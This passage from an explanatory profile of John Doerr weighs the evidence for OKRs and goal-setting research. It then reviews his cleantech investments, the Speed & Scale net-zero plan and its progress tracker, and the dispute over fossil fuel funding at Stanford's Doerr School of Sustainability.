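*Measure What Matters* relies on stories like these, mostly from organisations that did well. Doerr chose the stories and had a stake in some of the companies. He had backed Nuna, for example, a health-data company whose 15 employees took on a federal contract to build a database in one year for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor and disabled Americans. The book also covers Bono's campaigns against poverty and disease, where the objectives included debt relief for the poorest countries.

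These cases help people learn how to apply the method, but they can't show that it caused the success, because nobody knows how the same organisations would have done without it. Google also had an excellent search engine and, later, a hugely profitable advertising business. A fair test would include organisations that adopted OKRs and failed, as well as similar ones that succeeded without them.

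Nusca (2018), in *How John Doerr Keeps Companies On the Right Track*, reported Doerr's warning that OKRs are no silver bullet and cannot replace a strong culture or strong leadership. The warning is sensible, but it weakens the cases as evidence, since a company with both might well have succeeded without OKRs. Doerr made a stronger claim in an interview with ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, where he said that setting the right goals, rallying a team around them and tracking progress is often the difference between success and failure.

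Doerr also writes that a team which completes all its key results must have achieved its objective, and that if it hasn't, the OKR was poorly designed. Under this definition, failures count only against the people who wrote the OKRs, even though successes count in favour of the method.

### Experiments on specific, difficult goals

There is better evidence for one ingredient of OKRs, specific and difficult goals. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades studying them. In hundreds of experiments, with thousands of participants on four continents, people given such goals performed better than people told to do their best. Locke and Latham concluded in 2006 that performance rises steadily with the difficulty of the goal, as long as people are committed to it, can reach it and have no conflicting goals.

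Even their best-known critics accept the basic result. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, argued that researchers had overstated the benefits and largely ignored the harm. Most of the experiments, they pointed out, used simple tasks with an obvious measure, such as solving anagrams or making sales, while most jobs are more complex and harder to measure.

One of their concerns is that goals narrow people's attention. In an experiment they describe, students proofread a paragraph with both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given a goal for only one. In another, participants picked stocks with goals for both quantity and quality, and they sacrificed quality when both goals were hard. In a third, which simulated air traffic control, a performance goal interfered with learning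 the task.

The other main worry is cheating. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and a colleague found in 2004 that people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport how well they had done, especially when they had narrowly missed it. Ordóñez and colleagues also cite real cases such as the retailer Sears, which gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. The staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs.

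Locke and Latham (2009) replied angrily in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* According to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*, they accused the critics of relying too much on anecdotes and called them "reporters with an axe to grind". They accepted the cheating result but asked whether it was typical. They also said they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

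In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez and colleagues replied that cheating was not a typical finding because few experiments on goals had given anyone a chance to cheat. This is a good answer, since an experiment can't detect behaviour its design rules out. But Locke and Latham were right that cases like Sears can't show how often goals do harm, and neither side had the data to settle that.

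Doerr's version of the method guards against some of these problems. Several key results can cover more of a job than one quota does, and a team can pair a measure of quantity with one of quality. Keeping grades separate from pay removes one motive for cheating, though Ordóñez and colleagues also blame lax oversight and a weak ethical culture. The 70% standard should make it easier to admit a miss. It could still discourage people, since a 2000 experiment found that a challenging goal improved scores on an attention or intelligence test but left participants doubting their abilities.

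### Studies of OKRs themselves

Experiments on individual goals don't test the full combination of public goals, quarterly cycles and strict grading used in OKRs. Research on that combination consists mostly of case studies, interviews and surveys, which can show what people find useful or difficult but not how much difference OKRs make.

*Objectives and Key Results in Software Teams* is a case study of the habits that go with good OKRs in one large software team, the obstacles to adopting them and ways to improve them. Its review of earlier work includes proposals for using OKRs in universities and a study of utilities, which found that clear direction from the organisation was the element most strongly linked to work performance. Zasa and Buganza (2022), in *Developing a shared vision*, interviewed professionals and used their answers to build a model of how OKRs keep independent teams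 aligned. The model may be right, but the interviews did not test it against teams without OKRs.

More recent work has the same limits. A case study presented in January 2025 examined a financial technology company with more than a million customers and identified six challenges and six things that helped. Employees struggled to set goals and to fit OKRs to their actual tasks. The study did not estimate the effect of OKRs on performance.

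The most impressive numbers come from Mooncamp, which makes OKR software. Its *2022 OKR Impact Report* (2022) found that 83% of the decision makers surveyed saw a positive impact on their organisation, and that they rated OKRs 8.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend them. Mooncamp has a commercial interest in these results. Managers who chose a method are also poor judges of whether it worked, and those who gave up on it are less likely to answer such a survey.

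A convincing study would introduce OKRs to randomly chosen teams, leave similar teams as they were, and compare the two groups on results that neither had set as a target. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that clear, difficult goals often help, and that nobody knows how much the rest of the method adds.

### California's state agencies

Despite the lack of evidence, Doerr has a new prominent supporter in Governor Gavin Newsom of California. On the podcast, Doerr described a two-day meeting at Sunnylands, an estate in southern California, where Newsom gathered health-care leaders to work out how to make the state the healthiest in the country. Doerr taught them Grove's course. He said that Newsom arrived sceptical and left wanting OKRs for every agency in his administration.

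This account comes only from Doerr and describes what Newsom wanted, not what the agencies have done. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether any of it lasts.

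## What has he done about climate change, and with what results?

Doerr first took up climate change as an investor, leading Kleiner Perkins in the 2000s into cleantech, meaning companies whose products cut pollution or emissions. In 2021 he published a climate plan for the whole world, written as a set of OKRs, and in 2022 he and his wife Ann gave Stanford $1.1 billion to found a school. The early investments went badly, and the world is behind on most of the plan's targets. The school is too young to judge, and its acceptance of money from oil companies has divided Stanford.

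### The case for cleantech

According to Climate One's *John Doerr And Ryan Panchadsaram*, Doerr hosted a dinner in 2006 after a screening of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's climate documentary. His 15-year-old daughter Mary told him that his generation had created the problem and had better fix it. He repeated the story in March 2007 in a tearful TED talk, *Salvation (and profit) in greentech*.

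In most of the talk, Doerr lists good efforts that he thought would fall short. Walmart had promised to cut energy use in its existing stores by 20%. Brazil had replaced 40% of the gasoline in its cars with ethanol, but the country produced only 1.3% of the world's carbon dioxide. A Chinese mayor had asked why his country should sacrifice growth so that the West could go on wasting energy, and Doerr had no answer. He concluded that clean technology had to become the profitable choice, so that every country would pick it anyway. Energy was a $6 trillion business, and Kleiner Perkins was putting $200 million into green technology.

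He also called policy "paramount". In August 2006 he and seven others had lobbied seven undecided California legislators for AB 32, a bill to cap the state's greenhouse gas emissions. Six of them voted for it, and it passed the 80-seat Assembly by 47 to 32. The lobbying may not have decided the vote, since without those six the bill would still have had the 41 votes it needed. The bill itself mattered, since California met its 2020 emissions target four years early.

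### How the companies fared

Marinova reports that Kleiner Perkins invested $630 million in 54 cleantech companies between 2004 and 2009, an average of about $12 million each, and that 12 of its 22 partners spent at least some of their time on them. In May 2008 the firm also launched a $500 million fund for more mature cleantech companies.

Fisker Automotive made the Karma, a plug-in hybrid that cost around $100,000. The US Department of Energy agreed to lend it $529 million but stopped paying in 2011, when Fisker missed its targets. Fisker's battery supplier went bankrupt in 2012, and Fisker did in 2013.

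MiaSolé made thin-film solar panels, which replace the usual silicon wafers with a thin layer of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. It raised several hundred million dollars before Hanergy, a Chinese energy company, bought it for $30 million in a deal agreed in 2012.

In 2002, Kleiner Perkins invested in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity from natural gas without burning it. Bloom went public in 2018. Its shares rose severalfold in 2025, when data centres that could not get enough power from the grid ordered its fuel cells. That was 23 years after the first investment, while a venture fund typically runs for ten years.

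In his talk, Doerr presented Amyris, which engineered microbes to turn sugar into fuel, as an example of radical innovation. Amyris went public in 2010, but its fuel cost too much, so it moved into cosmetics ingredients. It filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

These companies were a poor match for venture funds, mostly because they needed factories. A software start-up can test its product for a few million dollars and then add customers at almost no cost. A solar start-up has to get its chemistry working in a laboratory and then build an expensive plant before it knows whether it can make panels cheaply. Its early investors must keep putting in money or end up with a smaller share of the company.

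Customers also don't care how clever a solar panel is, because the electricity is the same. MiaSolé's chances depended on silicon panels staying expensive, but Chinese manufacturers expanded and the price of panels fell from about $4 per watt in 2008 to under $1 in 2012. Doerr was right that clean energy would become an enormous business, but the cheap solar power he wanted for the climate ruined some of the companies he had expected to supply it.

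Other venture firms made the same mistake. Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan calculated in 2016 that venture investors put more than $25 billion into cleantech between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it.

### Did the investments flop?

Marinova wrote in 2019 that Kleiner Perkins's cleantech investments had "flopped". But when Doerr's climate book came out in 2021, he said the firm had invested about $1 billion in cleantech and that those investments were then worth about $3 billion.

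Marinova and Doerr can both be right, because they count different things. Marinova covered the companies the firm had backed by 2009, and she included the cost of missing Facebook, Twitter and Uber while its partners focused on fuel cells. She listed Nest, which Google bought for $3.2 billion, as a separate success, although its energy-saving thermostat could easily count as cleantech. Doerr's larger total must include later deals. One of the firm's later investments, the plant-based meat company Beyond Meat, went public nine days after her article appeared.

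Doerr's figure also depends on its date. Clean-energy shares were near a record in 2021, and some of the gains didn't last. Proterra, an electric bus maker that Kleiner Perkins had backed, went public that year and was bankrupt by 2023. Even at face value, tripling the money is a return of about 9% a year if the typical dollar was invested around 2008, which is not much for investments this risky. "Flopped" is a fair word for the bet Doerr described in 2007, though too harsh for the whole portfolio.

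Doerr stayed in the field and joined Bill Gates's energy fund (Korosec, 2016, *John Doerr On Why He Joined Bill Gates' Billion Dollar Energy Fund*). The fund planned to invest over 20 years, which suits companies like Bloom much better than a shorter period.

### A plan for 59 billion tons

*Speed & Scale* (2021), which Doerr wrote with Ryan Panchadsaram, an adviser at Kleiner Perkins, applies OKRs to the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The top-level goal is to reach net zero by 2050, meaning that the world emits no more than it removes from the air. The book starts from the United Nations' estimate that the world emitted 59 billion tons in 2019. Six of its ten objectives divide up that total.

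| Objective | Starting emissions (billion tons a year) | Emissions in 2050 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Electricity and heating | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| Food | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Nature | 6 | -1 | 7 |
| Industry | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Carbon removal | – | -10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **59** | **0** | **59** |

The figure for nature is negative because forests, soils and oceans would absorb more carbon than their destruction releases. The first five cuts leave 10 billion tons of emissions a year, which carbon removal has to offset.

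The other four objectives are to win the necessary policies, turn protest movements into action, innovate and invest. They have no targets for tons of emissions cuts because they are meant to speed up the first six. The key result for cars was for electric models to make up 50% of new sales by 2030 and 95% by 2040.

### Which measures are on course?

Doerr's organisation, also named Speed & Scale, publishes a tracker of the key results. The April 2026 edition has 52 of them, and Earth911's *The World Has a Decarbonization Scoreboard. Here’s What It Says* reports that only six are on track or met. Speed & Scale's *2026 Tracker Cheat Sheet* (2026) describes five good results:

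- **Electric cars:** There are more than 50 million on the road, up from 1 million a decade ago, and they make up over 25% of new car sales.
- **Solar and wind:** In the first three quarters of 2025 the world built enough of both to stop the growth of fossil fuels in electricity generation.
- **Cost of electricity:** Solar power costs 84% less than in 2010.
- **Company emissions:** Emissions from the operations and purchased energy of 249 large companies have fallen by 23% since 2019.
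- **Jobs:** Clean energy now employs 3 million more people than fossil fuels do.

The first three are real progress, though the rating for cars looks generous. Reaching the new target of 600 million electric cars by 2035 means adding about 55 million a year, and the world now buys roughly 20 million. The last two are weaker measures of climate progress. One covers only the 249 companies that have reported their emissions since 2019, and it leaves out their suppliers and customers, who account for 95% of their carbon footprint. The other counts new jobs, which do not cut emissions by themselves.

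Much of the rest is going badly. Speed & Scale gives its worst rating, Code Red, to methane from fossil fuels, to heating and cooling buildings, and to steel and cement. No commercial-scale plant makes net-zero steel from ore, and only one makes net-zero cement, but the plan needs thousands of each. Battery storage is growing but has to reach 100 times its present capacity by 2050. Speed & Scale no longer thinks the world can limit warming to 1.5°C, and its *Win Politics and Policy* puts warming on the current course at around 2.7°C.

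Outside assessments find a similar pattern. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026) reports that clean electricity is rapidly addressing the sources of about 60% of emissions, mainly power and road transport, while aviation, shipping, heavy industry and farming lag. Systems Change Lab's *State of Climate Action 2025* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion than Doerr's team. It found none of its 45 indicators on track to meet 2030 targets that would keep warming to 1.5°C, a harder standard than the one Speed & Scale now uses.

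The tracker is hard to compare with the book because the 2026 edition changed so much. The total to eliminate rose from 59 to 74 billion tons. Of that 15 billion increase, 12 billion comes from switching to Climate TRACE, which puts 2019 emissions at 71 billion tons, and 3 billion is actual growth. Climate TRACE estimates emissions from satellites and other sensors and relies less on government reports. That correction was sensible, but a change to the policy targets is harder to defend. In September 2025, Speed & Scale still wanted net-zero pledges for 2050 from the five largest emitters. The new target covers only China, the EU and the US, and leaves out India and Russia, which were missing the old one.

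The tracker also can't show what Doerr's plan has achieved, because it measures the whole world economy, and sales of electric cars and solar panels were already growing fast before the book came out. Governments and steelmakers that miss the plan's targets don't have to explain themselves to Doerr, whereas Intel managers who missed a target had to explain themselves to their peers every week.

### The reliance on carbon removal

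Carbon removal is the plan's most doubtful part. The book divides its 10 billion tons a year equally between natural methods, such as planting trees, and engineered ones, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide out of the air. Climate scientists were arguing about relying on carbon removal well before Doerr adopted the idea. In the journal Science in 2016, Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If governments count on future removal and it fails, the carbon dioxide they could have avoided emitting will already be in the air, and poorer countries will suffer most.

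In Doerr's defence, some emissions from farming and aviation are very hard to eliminate, so almost any net-zero plan needs some removal. His number was also mainstream, since the US National Academies of Sciences had suggested that the world might need to remove about 10 billion tons a year by mid-century.

The plan's target for carbon removal still looks far out of reach. Speed & Scale reports that the industry had removed just over 1 million tons by 2025, mostly by planting trees, and it has raised the target to 14 billion. Even if all of that first million had come in a single year, removal would have to grow by almost half every year until 2050 to reach the target. The share of the plan that depends on removal has risen from 17% to 19%. Anderson and Peters's warning applies to Doerr's plan, though he does ask for deep emissions cuts everywhere else first.

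### The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability

John and Ann Doerr's $1.1 billion gift for the new school, announced in May 2022, was the largest in Stanford's history. Other donors brought the total to $1.69 billion. The school opened that September as Stanford's first new school in about 70 years, although much of it came from the university's existing earth sciences school and two research institutes, Woods for the environment and Precourt for energy. It has six departments, including geophysics and oceans, as well as a marine station and an accelerator for start-ups. It began with about 90 faculty members and planned to add 60 over ten years. Doerr co-chairs its advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford.

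Researchers at the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability have published on subjects including water shortages, solar power and wildfire prevention. The dean, Arun Majumdar, has also promised two bigger projects, an alliance of companies that aim for net zero and plans to help particular countries cut their emissions. He called this a decade-long effort and hoped to report progress at the UN climate conference in November 2025 (Stanford University, 2024). Three months before the conference, the school's *Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education updates* still described both projects mostly as plans.

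The Stanford Daily reports that the school does not do political advocacy. This is normal for a university, but it means Doerr's largest gift does not directly fund the kind of work he called paramount in 2007.

### The dispute over fossil fuel money

Before the school opened, Majumdar said it would work with fossil fuel companies and accept their money. E&E News' *Forgo fossil fuel funds?* reported that more than 900 students, staff and alumni eventually urged Stanford to refuse such funding.

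Fossil fuel companies fund research at the school in two main ways. They sponsor particular projects, and they pay membership fees to affiliate programmes, in which several companies support a group of researchers. The Stanford Daily's *Fossil fuels fund Doerr School of Sustainability research, data shows* (2024) found that they gave more than $68 million for sponsored research between 2011 and 2023, or roughly $5 million a year. This was about a fifth of the total in the departments that now form the school. Affiliate fees bring in about another $5.5 million a year, according to the *Draft Report of the Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education* (Brest, Satz and colleagues, 2024), by a committee that Stanford's president set up in December 2022.

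Critics worry most about fossil fuel companies' influence on research. Scientific American's *Fossil-Fuel Money Will Undermine Stanford’s New Sustainability School* argued that their money would warp the school's research agenda, since academics tend to study what someone will pay for. Some affiliate programmes, including one on natural gas, gave companies seats on their boards. The critics also argue that the school can afford to refuse the money. If Stanford invested the Doerrs' entire gift and spent 5% a year, it would have $55 million annually, ten times the affiliate fees from fossil fuel companies.

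KQED's *‘Don’t Look Up’ Writer’s Nonprofit Roasts Stanford for Fossil Fuel Funding* reported that Majumdar replied in 2022 that the school should be open to companies making "measurably meaningful efforts to be part of the solution". He added that their money would not pay for general operations. The directors of the affiliate programmes told the committee that the fees also support foreign graduate students who may have no other funding, and that the faculty choose every project.

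In June 2024 the committee recommended against a ban, mainly to protect academic freedom. Stanford lets researchers seek money from any source, and its rules forbid "institutional orthodoxy", an official position on political questions. The committee thought that deciding which oil companies have a credible plan to cut emissions would mean taking such a position. It left open an exception for a company that consistently falsified scientific results. Stanford's president endorsed the recommendations.

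The argument about orthodoxy is reasonable, but the committee handled bias less well. Brest and colleagues acknowledged research indicating that policy studies paid for by fossil fuel companies tend to favour fossil fuels. They answered that any funder might influence research and that academics should disclose who pays them. Disclosure warns readers about bias but does not remove it. The committee also did not examine sponsored research, which accounted for about half of the money, because it considered that research protected by academic freedom.

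It did find that the university had been lax. Many affiliate programmes' websites lacked information that Stanford requires, and many professors did not know the rules or thought nobody enforced them. The school began publishing each company's payments in January 2024. That summer, a second committee reported that the school's programmes mostly followed the rules, but that some needed to clarify what their advisory boards do.

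A class at Stanford's law school then studied when the university should cut ties with companies that mislead the public. *Dissociation from Companies Engaged in Misleading Communications* (Abraham, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The school lists the class's recommendation as accepted, but its update doesn't name any company it has dropped.

The affiliate programmes continue, and many students still object. *Stanford Students’ Say on Fossil Fuel Funding* (2026), a survey of more than 400 students, found that over 70% considered the funding a net negative. Jef Caers, a professor at the school, has pledged to take no new money from fossil fuel companies. The school's leaders seem unlikely to follow him. Majumdar was still dean in July 2026, when Stanford University (2026) announced that Inês Azevedo would take over the Woods Institute in September. She was on the five-member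 committee that advised against a ban.
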